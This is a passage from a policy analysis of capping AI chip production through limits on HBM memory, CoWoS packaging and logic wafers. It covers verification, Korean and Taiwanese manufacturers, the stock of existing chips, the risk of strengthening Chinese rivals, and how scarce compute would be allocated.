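| CoWoS, at 130,000 wafers a month | 1.56 million wafers, 80% for AI chips | 14 million | 26 million |
| N3 logic, at the late-2025 rate | 1.54 million wafers, 86% for AI | 13 million | 20 million |

The three freezes have almost the same effect, so the choice between them depends on timing and side effects. Packaging tools take about eight months to arrive, so blocking them would reduce chip output within a year or so. Many of the memory and logic factories due in 2027 and 2028 are already under construction, so a ban on starting new ones would do little before 2029 unless it also kept machines out of those being built.

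None of the freezes would stop compute from growing. Fourteen million Rubins equal about 85 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold through the end of 2026. Designers could also spread a frozen input across more chips. At 192 GB per chip, the same HBM would be enough for 21 million Rubins. An effective cap would have to cover at least two inputs or limit the performance of each chip.

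A cap that allowed only replacements would be much tighter. If the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 last five years on average, replacing them with Rubins would take about 1.8 million chips a year, which would use an eighth of 2026's HBM output. Memory makers could use the rest of their HBM wafers for ordinary DRAM, but TSMC would have no comparable use for most of its packaging lines.

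Other plans for slowing AI development apply to chips after they are made. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres. Satellites could check much of the compliance with such a limit, but each new generation of chips does more computation with the same power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that auditors check how AI companies use their compute, for example to enforce a rule that 70% of it serve outside customers. Neither plan uses memory or packaging as a point of control. The group's international plan also acts earlier in the supply chain. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), it combines control of chip supply with audited sites and aims to track 98.5% of chips.

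Political support for a slowdown is thin. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit with China might be impossible.

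Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Access to HBM could also serve as an inducement. The risk consultancy RANE (2025) noted that Beijing insisted on including HBM in any trade deal, so China might accept some inspections in return. This works only while China cannot make enough HBM itself.

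### Korea and Taiwan

The factories that matter most are in South Korea and Taiwan, while most of these proposals come from the United States. The US government can put a lot of pressure on both countries. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that a rule of 29 August 2025 made Samsung and SK Hynix apply for individual licences to send equipment to their own plants in China.

Such pressure can stop a shipment, but a treaty needs long-term cooperation. Samsung and SK Hynix would have to admit inspectors, perhaps including Chinese ones, to factories full of trade secrets. They would also lose some of their most profitable sales. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with leverage over AI to the treaty's council, and South Korea would be an obvious choice. Including Taiwan would be harder, because China claims it as its territory and would probably refuse to let it sign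 as a state.

The industry already objects to milder measures. In July 2026 the chip association SEMI warned the Trump administration that intervening in the memory market would worsen the shortage (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI represents companies that profit from high prices, but its concern about investment is reasonable. Memory makers already build cautiously because they fear a glut, and the prospect of a cap would give them another reason not to build.

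### Chips already in use

Limits on new production don't affect the chips that companies already own. A developer with 5% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could do a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, 16 times the size of Grok 4's. Some chips would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a named owner. China has about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown owners have the other 3.4 million. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

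This problem shrinks as long as production continues. If logic limits output, chips sold after 2026 would make up about 70% of the installed total by late 2028, so a register that began in 2027 would soon cover most of the world's compute. Under a strict production cap, old chips would remain a large share of the total for longer, so countries that wanted such a cap would also have to find and monitor existing chips. Scher and colleagues require members to do this within 120 days. They also ban the unauthorised salvage of parts from retired chips, which would keep old HBM out of new packages.

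Chips that don't use HBM, like Huawei's 950PR, are a more lasting weakness of HBM controls. They generate text poorly, so a limit on HBM would still restrict text generation, but inspectors would have to count logic dies to find these chips.

### Whether controls build up a rival

The HBM rule has already pushed Chinese chip designers towards CXMT. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually establish their own chip production, which would end the opportunity to exert control through a concentrated supply chain.

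Rhodium Group uses scenarios to estimate how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030, and how far rapid growth in Chinese production would narrow that lead.

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a larger gap whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. They would fail to widen the gap only if they turned slow growth into fast growth, since the gap would then be fivefold under either policy. CXMT's delays since the 2024 rule are evidence against an effect that large. Controls on the tools for making HBM probably matter more by 2030 than controls on the stacks, because the tool controls help determine how fast Chinese production grows.

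### Who gets scarce chips

Any policy that makes chips scarcer also raises their price, which the richest developers can afford. The 2026 shortage shows the effect when there is no cap. CNAS notes that Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power, in a year when the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion. At the $2.40 an hour that AI labs have paid for H100s, $30 million would rent about 1,400 of them for a year, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

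CNAS wants Congress to increase the programme's funding. This would help researchers, but when supply is fixed, a subsidy only moves chips from one user to another and raises the price for everyone else. A government that capped production would probably have to allocate some chips directly. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote about 25% of their compute to safety research that they publish, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits.

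Concentration appeals somewhat to regulators because a few large developers are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing outside the rules. The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold exempts hobbyists and small laboratories, but it would not help a university or start-up that needs a thousand chips and must bid against OpenAI for them.
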